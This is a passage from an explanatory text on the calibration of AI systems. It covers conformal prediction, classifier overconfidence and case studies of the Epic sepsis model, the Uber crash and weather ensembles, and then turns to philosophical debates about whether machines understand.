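4. For a new message, output every category whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

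If the cut-off is 0.85, the software keeps each category with a probability of at least 15%. A message with probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2% gets one category, while a message with 60%, 30% and 10% gets two. The number of categories kept shows how uncertain the system is.

The guarantee follows from counting. Imagine adding the new message's score to the 999 old ones. If the new message is no different in kind from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In 900 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off, so the set contains the correct category with a probability of at least 90%:

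Pr(correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

Here α is the accepted error rate. The proof doesn't depend on how good the model is. A poor model still reaches 90%, but with larger sets, and in the worst case it lists all three categories every time.

The 90% guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect the probability of seeing them. Independent random draws from the same stream of messages meet this condition. It is broken if a new product brings in unfamiliar complaints, or if the labelled cases include only messages that somebody complained about. The 90% is an average over possible sets of 999 cases. For a particular set, the long-run figure will typically be within two percentage points of 90%.

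An average can hide a serious failure in one group. If nine tenths of the messages are in English, and the sets contain the right category for 95% of those but only 45% of the others, the overall figure is still 90% (0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%). A separate cut-off for each language would fix this, provided that each has enough labelled cases. With an error target of 10%, eight cases are too few to exclude any category, because the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest of eight scores. The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single category, which staff would be most tempted to act on without checking.

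Language models pose a further problem because nobody can list every possible answer to an open question. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) address this by making the answer less specific. Their method splits a reply into claims, scores each claim for confidence and deletes those below a threshold. To set the threshold, they find the lowest value for each labelled reply at which every remaining claim is true, then choose a cut-off from these values in the way described above. On factual questions and mathematics, the method achieved correctness guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output.

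This would produce a shorter version of the 20-claim biography discussed earlier instead of a refusal. An empty reply would also satisfy the guarantee, so a tester has to report how much text remains. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* objects that conformal methods impose calibration from outside on a model that lacks it. For a user, where the guarantee comes from matters less than whether future questions resemble the labelled ones.

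### What users take from an answer

A well-calibrated confidence estimate helps only if it reaches the person who has to decide. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be right. Participants saw answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations written by the model. When they saw the models' default explanations, they overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' internal confidence did.

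Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when they were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This remedy depends on how well the model's internal confidence tracks its accuracy. If the model is highly confident in a wrong answer, the matched wording will also present that answer with high confidence.

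A company could measure its model's calibration correctly and still mislead customers by leaving out the model's confidence percentage or surrounding it with fluent detail. Testing for this means asking users how much they trust particular answers and comparing their trust with whether the answers were correct, using the same calibration measures used for the model.

### What to record

A useful monitoring record starts with the confidence recorded when the system answers, before anyone knows the outcome. It should include whether the figure is a token probability, a stated number or a rating of tone, because switching between them could look like a change in calibration. If the company adjusts the figure before showing it, both versions are worth keeping.

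To measure how often a deployed system is right, someone has to check a random sample of its answers. User complaints are a poor substitute because users don't report every error. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence and 150 are wrong, but users report only 50 of the errors. A company relying on complaints would calculate an accuracy of 95% and think the system underconfident, when it was right only 85% of the time. Checking 400 randomly chosen answers would typically give an estimate within two percentage points of the true accuracy. Answers whose outcomes are still unknown should be marked as unresolved, because counting them as right would hide the errors that take longest to emerge.

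Each entry should also record the subgroup, such as the language, subject or type of customer. Ideally, the company would choose the subgroups before looking at the results, as Dawid proposed for weather forecasts. Otherwise it will find some small group that scores badly by chance, and may overlook a larger one that matters.

The record should include abstentions because a system can lower its error rate by declining more questions. The company can check whether the system declines the right ones by having the model answer a sample of the declined questions without showing users the answers. If most of those answers are correct, the threshold is too strict or the confidence scores don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones well.

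Recording the date and model version with each answer makes drift visible. A system might always state 90% confidence but be right 95% of the time in January and 85% in June. If it answers the same number of questions in each month, it looks perfectly calibrated over the two months combined. Separate monthly figures would show the decline, and the company would know that it needs fresh labelled cases to reset a conformal cut-off chosen in January.

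## Do other automated systems make confident errors?

Image classifiers were making confident errors long before chatbots became popular, and systems that predict illness or steer cars make them too. These systems don't write prose that could sound confident, so their certainty shows in a probability, in whether an alarm sounds, or in an action based on a single prediction. Weather forecasting has done much better, for reasons that show what calibration requires.

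### Why image classifiers became overconfident

An image classifier calculates a score z for every class it can choose. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

P(class k) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The highest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives each class 50%, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring class 88%.

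In 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a shallow network designed in the 1990s, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.049. A much more accurate network with 110 layers had an ECE of 0.165, because its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

The paper traces this to the training objective, the logarithmic score. Once a large network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can still improve its score by becoming more confident in those labels. The score penalizes confident errors, but the network makes almost none on the training images. It makes more errors on new images, and it gives those wrong labels high confidence too. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic score on them got worse, so a developer who looked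 only at accuracy would have kept training.

The paper's remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by the same number T before the softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the best logarithmic score on labelled images held back from training. With two classes and T = 2, a gap of 2 between their scores becomes 1, and 88% confidence becomes 73%. The leading class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, and with two classes neither does discrimination. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

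Later networks did not continue the trend towards overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 models and found that some of the newest, including Vision Transformers, were both accurate and well calibrated. The amount of pretraining data did not explain the difference. In one family of models, increasing it from 1.3 million to 300 million images left the ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues suspect that the architecture (how a network's parts are arranged) matters more.

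Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, then found underconfidence in three more recent models. ConvNeXt labelled 86.2% of ordinary test photographs correctly but was underconfident, with an ECE of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling brought both ECEs to about 0.02. Neural networks are therefore not always overconfident, and a buyer can't tell from a model's age or accuracy whether it is overconfident or underconfident. The results for web photographs also did not hold for medical images. On those, convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, were better calibrated than transformers of any generation.

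### When the images change

The best value of T depends on the images used to choose it. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of distribution shift by applying 16 kinds of distortion to images, such as blur, at five strengths. With temperature scaling, the ECE stayed low for mild distortions but rose considerably for stronger ones. When the researchers randomly replaced some of the input categories in a task of predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than leaving the probabilities alone.

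Deep ensembles did best overall. To make one, developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and average their probabilities. Suppose five copies must choose between two classes, and each gives its choice 95%. If all five agree, the average for that class is 95%. If they split three to two, the average for the majority's choice is 59% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5%). The copies have all learned the familiar images but may disagree about unfamiliar ones, so confidence falls where it should. Five copies achieved most of the benefit. An ensemble has the same weakness as semantic entropy, because copies that all make the same mistake produce a confident average.

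Hekler and colleagues found that the newer models stayed better calibrated under shift, partly because they started out underconfident. On a freshly collected set of test photographs, their ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. Shift tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the initial underconfidence. Correcting the underconfidence first removes this margin. For EVA, one of the newer models, temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised the ECE on the most severely distorted images by 0.034.

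A similar problem appeared with chest X-rays. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures on one collection of X-rays and applied them to another. The fitted values were below 1, which raises confidence. On the new collection, the ECE changed little and in no consistent direction, but the models' confidence in their wrong predictions rose systematically, which a check of the ECE alone could miss. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images and found that a temperature fitted on clear images left the ECE under heavy cloud almost unchanged, at 0.403 compared with 0.400 before scaling.

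In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report the largest of these tests on realistic changes. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a different hospital scanner. The best results came from ensembles of models fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of data. For a single model, adding a few unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, to the set used for the correction helped most. This often worsened calibration on familiar images. A developer therefore has to decide how much change to prepare for, which can't be determined from familiar images alone.

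### Confidence far from the training data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that for a common type of network, some inputs must produce almost complete certainty. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs 0 if its input is negative and otherwise outputs the input unchanged. As long as the same units receive positive inputs, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides its possible inputs into a finite number of regions, with one such function in each.

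1. Take any input x and multiply it by a growing number α. The result αx moves outwards along a straight line.
2. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are finitely many, the line eventually stays in a single region for good.
3. In that region, the score of class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The gap between the top class and any other class j is α(v_top − vⱼ) · x + (a_top − aⱼ), which grows in proportion to α.
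4. As the gap grows, the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1.

If the constants are zero, an input whose scores for two classes differ by 2 gets 88% confidence. Five times further out, the difference is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%, although the input is now less like the training data. The formula has no term for distance from the training examples, so that distance can't lower the confidence. With temperature scaling at T = 5, the network still reaches the same confidence, only five times further out.

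The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel brightness has a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore tested four networks on images of random noise, which they brightened until the confidence reached 99.9%. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the median brightening factor was 8.1. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, confidence was still above 95% for between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images, depending on the network.

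To remedy this, they trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise, including the variations of each noise image that raised confidence most. In the CIFAR-10 network, the share of overconfident predictions in this test fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Average confidence on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of its classes, fell from 80% to 26%. It stayed at 76% on photographs of everyday objects and animals that were also outside its classes. The training helped least with unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, which are probably the more common problem in use.

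*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the network instead, adding an extra class whose score depends on the squares of the network's internal features. Far from the training data, this score grows faster than the linear scores of the ordinary classes, so the extra class receives almost all the probability. The guarantee applies only far from the data. Hein's theorem is also limited, since it covers only piecewise linear networks. This excludes Vision Transformers, for example, because of their attention and normalisation steps.

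Images of ordinary brightness can also produce this kind of certainty. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to search for unrecognisable images. The algorithm changes an image at random and keeps the new version if the classifier gives it a higher probability for some class than it gave any earlier image. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced patterns that look like static, yet a network that reads handwritten digits classified them as particular digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

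A network trained on 1.3 million photographs was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds its median confidence was about 22%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached 99%. Regular patterns worked much better, reaching a median of 88% after 5,000 rounds. The image for "starfish" contained the blue of water and the orange of a starfish but did not show a starfish. A classifier has to learn only what distinguishes its classes from one another, so a few distinctive colours or textures can be enough. When the researchers retrained the digit network to recognise such images as a separate class, the algorithm found new ones that fooled it. The researchers searched for these images deliberately, so the results show that such errors exist but don't measure how often ordinary photographs would cause them.

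### Predicting sepsis in hospital

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems, repeatedly calculates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

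The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* describes the discrimination and calibration of Epic's sepsis prediction model as poor. The model's AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic's own fact sheet gives a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct.

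Out of 1,000 hospital stays, about 70 would involve sepsis. The model would catch 23 of these and miss 47. It would raise somewhat fewer than 200 alerts, about seven in eight of them false. False alerts take up staff time and lead staff to ignore the system. A missed case gets a low score, which may reassure a doctor who relies on it.

The main dispute was over what the model should predict. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team says that Epic defined the onset of sepsis differently, using billing codes alone, and that its analysis was not wrong. Hospitals assign these codes to be paid, and the codes are a poor record of when a patient became ill. A model can predict them well and still be of little use to doctors, especially if its score rises only after they have started treatment. Wong and colleagues excluded scores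 that came after a clinician had intervened, which makes for a fairer test of an early warning.

A second cause was differences between hospitals. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version was a regression with static coefficients, so it weighted each risk factor the same way everywhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC in outside tests ranged from 0.47 (worse than chance) to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The Michigan result therefore describes one health system, not every hospital that used the model.

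Epic released a second version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, trains on each hospital's own patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, so it addresses both problems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reported an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. Epic cited this test in a statement to the health-technology reporter Anuja Vaidya, who was writing about an analysis based largely on the company's older models. But in the same test, results differed widely between institutions, a low share of alerts were correct and the alert burden was high.

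A model can be good at telling sick patients from healthy ones and still produce mostly false alerts when the illness is rare. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. If 7% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients produce 56 correct alerts and 93 false ones. If only 2% have it, there are 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones, although the model is no worse at telling patients apart. Repeated scoring adds more alerts, because one high score during a long stay is enough to trigger one. A test that uses only each patient's highest score can therefore give different results from one that judges every score separately.

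### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's records to reconstruct how the system had classified her and what path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
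|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other object, alternating | Along the next lane, or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the system could not use what they recorded. A system needs at least two positions of the same object to tell which way it is moving. Uber's software kept a history of each object's positions, but whenever it reclassified an object, it stopped using the earlier positions to predict the object's path. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally expected vehicles and bicycles to follow their lane.

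At a typical walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes. Even a crude extrapolation from a second or two of continuous tracking would have shown Herzberg heading towards the car's lane. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

The report gives no probabilities for the labels, so we can't tell from the crash whether the classifier was miscalibrated. But the software treated the classifier's output as certain, since at each moment it planned around one label and one path. The rapid changes of label were a sign of uncertainty, like a language model's different answers to a repeated question. A more cautious design would keep an object's tracking history when its label changed, and slow the car if any of the object's plausible paths crossed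 the car's own.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the system had detected the danger, but it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits. It also withheld braking for one second, which Uber had designed it to do to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's history when the object's label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised system began to brake more than four seconds before the original time of impact.

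The software was only part of the cause. The safety board said the probable cause was that the car's human operator failed to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had switched off the car manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving, which left the operator as the only safeguard against a wrong prediction.

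### Why weather forecasts can be calibrated

The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small error in today's measurements can grow into a large error in next week's forecast. Since 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has accounted for this with an ensemble. It calculates about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, with small random changes to the simulated physics. If it rains in 15 of 50 forecasts, the raw probability of rain is 30%. Unlike the members of a deep ensemble of image classifiers, each forecast represents one possible course of the weather.

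An AI model can't learn such a range by minimising its squared error. Suppose the temperature tomorrow is equally likely to be 18°C or 22°C. A forecast of 20°C has a squared error of 4 every time, while a forecast of either real possibility averages 8. The model therefore learns to predict 20°C, which will not happen. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this. For an ensemble forecast and an observed value y, it is

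CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the forecast. The first term penalises distance from the outcome, and the second gives credit for spread. Lower is better. The score equals the Brier score added up over every possible temperature threshold, so it is also proper. For the example, the average scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
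| 18°C or 22°C, equally likely | 1 |
| 20°C for certain | 2 |
| 18°C for certain | 2 |
| 14°C or 26°C, equally likely | 3 |

The honest forecast scores best, and both too little spread and too much cost points.

ECMWF trains its AI ensemble, which became operational in July 2025, directly on a version of this score. During training, the model produces a few forecasts from the same starting point with different random inputs, and the score compares them as a group with the weather that followed. ECMWF adjusts the second term for the small number of forecasts, because the unadjusted score would favour too little spread.

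GenCast, a diffusion model that Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2024, learns the range in another way. In training, the developers add random noise to a real state of the atmosphere, and the model learns to remove it, given the two preceding states. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and turns it in stages into a possible state 12 hours ahead. Thirty of these 12-hour steps give a 15-day forecast, and starting from different noise gives a different member of the ensemble. The developers trained GenCast on reconstructed weather from 1979 to 2018. On weather from 2019, it had a better CRPS than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

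A better CRPS could come from accuracy alone, so forecasters also check the spread. In a calibrated ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member. With M members, this implies that

√((M + 1)/M) × spread ≈ error of the ensemble average

where the spread is the typical standard deviation of the members and the error is a root mean square. If the left side is smaller, the ensemble is overconfident. A second check counts where the observation falls among the sorted members, using the same argument as conformal prediction. Fifty members leave 51 places for it, all equally likely, so it should lie outside the whole ensemble 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. If that happens 15% of the time, the ensemble is too narrow. GenCast did well on both checks, though its test covered only one year.

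Forecasters can make these checks because the outcome of every forecast is measured within 15 days, few people dispute the measurement, and acting on the forecast doesn't change the temperature. They can repeat the comparison daily at thousands of places. By contrast, doctors who respond to a sepsis alert may prevent the event it predicted, and a person's birthday gives a language model only one case to learn from.

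Calibration is harder to check for rare weather. Suppose an ensemble has given a 20% chance of a violent storm on 50 occasions. If it is well calibrated, about 10 storms should have occurred, but anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. Fifty forecasts are therefore too few to distinguish a well-calibrated ensemble from one whose predicted storms really occur 10% or 30% of the time.

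## What would it mean for a machine to understand?

GenCast gives well-calibrated probabilities of rain, but calibration alone does not show that it understands the weather. A meteorologist can also explain why rain is coming and what would have to change for the day to stay dry. Philosophers distinguish this kind of understanding from being right, although they disagree about what it consists of and whether a computer program could ever have it.

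### Knowing that something is so and understanding why

A person can know that the milk is sour without knowing why. In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, Lipton uses this gap to test theories of explanation, and he calls the intrinsic benefit of an explanation "understanding". Philosophers widely agree that someone can memorise a correct explanation without understanding it, because they lack the reasoning abilities that are part of understanding. For example, a child who has heard that the milk is sour "because the fridge door was open" can repeat this correctly and still not expect the cream to be sour too. This is a problem for the simplest theory, that understanding why means knowing the cause.

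Alison Hills lists such abilities in her paper *Understanding Why* (2016). Suppose the milk is sour because someone left the fridge door open over a hot weekend, and the warmth let bacteria multiply and turn milk sugar into acid. Someone who understands this can, in the right circumstances:

1. follow another person's explanation of how the open door led to the sour taste;
2. explain it in their own words;
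3. infer the result from the cause, so that on finding the door open they expect sour milk before tasting it;
4. do the same in a similar case, such as expecting cream to spoil after a long power cut;
5. give the right cause when they start from the result, blaming the open door and not the weekend's thunderstorm, which folklore holds responsible for sour milk;
6. do this in a similar case too, such as tracing spoiled cream at a picnic to melted ice in the cool box.

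The similar cases best distinguish understanding from memory, because a memorised sentence about a fridge door doesn't help with a question about a cool box.

On a related view, understanding means grasping what an outcome depends on. Someone who understands why the milk spoiled knows that it would have stayed fresh with the fridge door shut, and that a broken fridge light would have made no difference. They also know that an unopened carton of long-life milk would have survived even with the door open, because it contains almost no live bacteria. *Explanation, understanding, and control* (Smith, 2014) connects understanding to action. On this account, understanding requires having a representation of a successful explanation and being able to use it to form rational intentions across a range of conditions, such as deciding to move the milk to a neighbour's fridge when the power fails.

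Some philosophers reply that knowing a correct explanation already requires these abilities. That dispute changes little for machines, because on either view reciting an explanation is not enough for understanding.

Testers can check most of these abilities by asking a language model questions. But its training text probably contains many explanations of spoiled milk, so a good answer may come from memory. A better test changes a factor in a way that no text is likely to cover. For example, the tester could suppose that the bacteria in the carton multiply only below 5°C. A system that understands how spoilage depends on temperature should then infer that leaving the fridge door open would have kept the milk fresh.

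### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that a program could give all the right answers and still understand nothing. His immediate target was a set of programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so.

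Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. People pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that Chinese readers can't distinguish from a native speaker's answers.

1. Someone who knows no Chinese could carry out any program for answering questions in Chinese.
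2. That person would still not understand the questions or the answers.
3. A computer running the program has nothing relevant that this person lacks.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

Searle's conclusion applies only to programs. He counts the brain as a machine and allows that another machine with equivalent causal powers could think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains the underlying idea as a contrast between syntax (handling symbols by their form) and semantics (their meaning). Because the argument covers every program, it would still apply with a faster computer or a larger training set.

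According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and his notes, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the calculations in his head. He would then contain the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that no part of the man can do what the man himself cannot, which isn't generally true. A program that imitates an old games console can read games that a laptop's own operating system cannot, even though the program runs entirely inside the laptop. Searle anticipates something like this and compares the two supposed subsystems in the man. He says the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more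 than that, so neither can use its own view as a premise.

Scale also makes the intuition less reliable. GPT-3 needs roughly one multiplication for each of its 175 billion parameters to produce a token, so at one multiplication per second, the man would spend about 5,500 years on a single token. Searle could fairly reply that his premises don't depend on speed. The thought experiment does show that a person can follow a program without learning what its symbols mean. But the conclusion that nothing in the room understands also requires the claim that formal organisation can never produce meaning, which the thought experiment doesn't independently support.

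Searle has a better argument against relying on answers alone. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for cognition, all sorts of systems without minds would count as cognitive. That is a good reason to examine how a system arrives at its answers.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), reach a narrower conclusion, about what a system can learn from text. They call the observable side of language, such as marks, sounds or bytes, its form. Meaning is a relation between expressions, E, and the communicative intents, I, that people use them to evoke:

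M ⊆ E × I

To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. If someone says "Open the window!", the intent concerns a window, so the relation leads outside language. From this they argue:

1. Meaning relates form to something outside language.
2. A language model learns only by predicting strings, so its training data contains form alone.
3. Form alone does not carry enough signal to learn the relation.
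4. A language model therefore cannot learn meaning.

Their octopus story supports the claim about missing signal. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. Small talk goes well. When the other speaker describes how to build a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because similarly worded messages used to get that reply. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words with sticks or bears.

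Searle assumes the program answers perfectly, whereas Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Later assistants do much better on requests like this, but they are not clear counterexamples, because many have learned from images, human ratings or the results of running code, which puts them outside Bender and Koller's definition of a language model.

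One reply to the argument is that meaning doesn't have to depend on anything outside language. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite researchers who hold that meaning arises from conceptual role, or how a concept relates to other concepts. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give the example of "bachelor", which nobody grasps without connecting it to "man" and "unmarried". In this sense the octopus might understand a good deal about coconuts. The account suits "bachelor" better than "tickle", which people connect to a sensation. It also doesn't fully explain words used for pointing, such as "left". A reader could learn from text that left is the opposite of right and that the heart lies slightly to the left, and still be unable to point left.

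Another response is to accept that meaning reaches outside language but deny that text is cut off from the world. People write about bears partly because of what bears do, so the world influences which sentences occur together. Bender and Koller grant that what the octopus learns reflects the speakers' intents. They also imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without seeing what any program does when it runs. But public code often includes tests that give the expected output for a given input, and these tests are form that also records what programs do. The octopus overheard two people, whereas a large model's training text may include advice from people who have met bears.

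Such traces may be enough for useful advice about sticks, but they would not let a model without senses pick a coconut out of a row of objects, which Bender and Koller also expect of someone who knows the word. The claim about missing signal is therefore too strong when applied to how the parts of a domain relate, but more convincing when applied to how words refer to particular things.

Beckmann and Queloz also describe an argument by Mollo and Millière about how internal states could represent the world. A state can acquire a function through selection, and training selects states for their effects on prediction. If a state has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, it is in error when it activates for something else, so it can misrepresent the world. But training selects for predicting text. If many web pages repeat a misconception, a state that helps reproduce it is performing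 its function even though the result is false. The bridge state's function may then be to track what people write about bridges, which usually but not always matches the facts.

### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer report that in a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in natural-language processing, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. They suggest that there may be several modes of understanding. The human mode relies on concepts, which they describe as mental models of external things and of one's own internal state, including knowledge of causes. With these concepts, people need little data and favour compact theories, such as Newton's gravity, which replaced Ptolemy's elaborate description of planetary motion. A statistical model might have a different mode, which needs far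 more data but makes predictions that people can't, as DeepMind's AlphaFold does for protein structure.

This does not mean that every system with a high score understands. BERT, an early language model, did nearly as well as people on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away many of the answers. When they changed the questions to remove these cues, BERT's accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing. Mitchell and Krakauer wonder whether it would still make sense to call such correlations shortcuts if they supported everything that human understanding does. That depends on how far the correlations hold in new conditions, and BERT's failed when the questions changed.

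*Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a framework in which the standard for understanding depends on the questions, answers and explanations required. A householder and a microbiologist could then both understand why the milk is sour, though each would be judged against a different set of questions.

Beckmann and Queloz look for levels of understanding in a model's internal mechanisms. In conceptual understanding, the model connects different descriptions of one thing to a single internal feature. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects features into facts, such as that Marie Curie was a physicist, and may update those facts as a situation changes. In principled understanding, it replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them.

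Their main example of a principle is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first the network got the training examples right but failed on most new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had come to treat numbers as angles on a circle. In simplified form, it adds a and b by giving each possible answer c the score

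Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes five whole-number values, each corresponding to a circle that turns at a different speed. For c = 13, the bracket is 113 and every cosine is 1. For c = 12, the cosine is 0.998 at k = 1, which barely separates the two answers, but it would be −0.10 at k = 30. Adding several speeds together leaves one clear winner.

Beckmann and Queloz hold that this circuit functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding. The case is weaker by Hills's list, because the network has at most two of the six abilities. It can infer results, including for new pairs of numbers, but it can't follow an explanation, give one, or work back from 13 to the numbers that produced it.

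The circuit is also fixed once training ends. Beckmann and Queloz call this crystallised understanding, as opposed to fluid understanding, which is the ability to find a new rule on the spot. They say language models are weaker at the fluid kind and cite the ARC-AGI puzzles as evidence. In these puzzles, a system must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Later models have done much better on them, so the evidence is now weaker.

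A high score still doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and differ greatly in quality. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the final digits. In logic problems, a circuit that follows the form of an argument competes with others that respond to its content. Models are less likely to accept a valid argument that some apples are institutions than one that all apples are fruits. A model can therefore have a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding, yet give an answer determined by other mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them in favour of a few unifying principles, and that this ability is what makes human understanding a basis for trust.

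### What a world model is

In several of these accounts, understanding depends on whether a system has an internal model of the world. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism may carry a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions, which lets it try out alternatives before acting. The relations between the model's parts must resemble those in the thing it represents, but the two don't have to look alike. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that combines movements in the way that the causes of the tides combine.

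Engineers who build robots and game-playing systems now use "world model" for a component that predicts how a situation will change after an action. Researchers who study language models use it for internal states that track a situation, such as the board position in experiments with Othello. In both senses, a world model is an internal representation of how some domain is structured and changes, which the system uses to produce its outputs.

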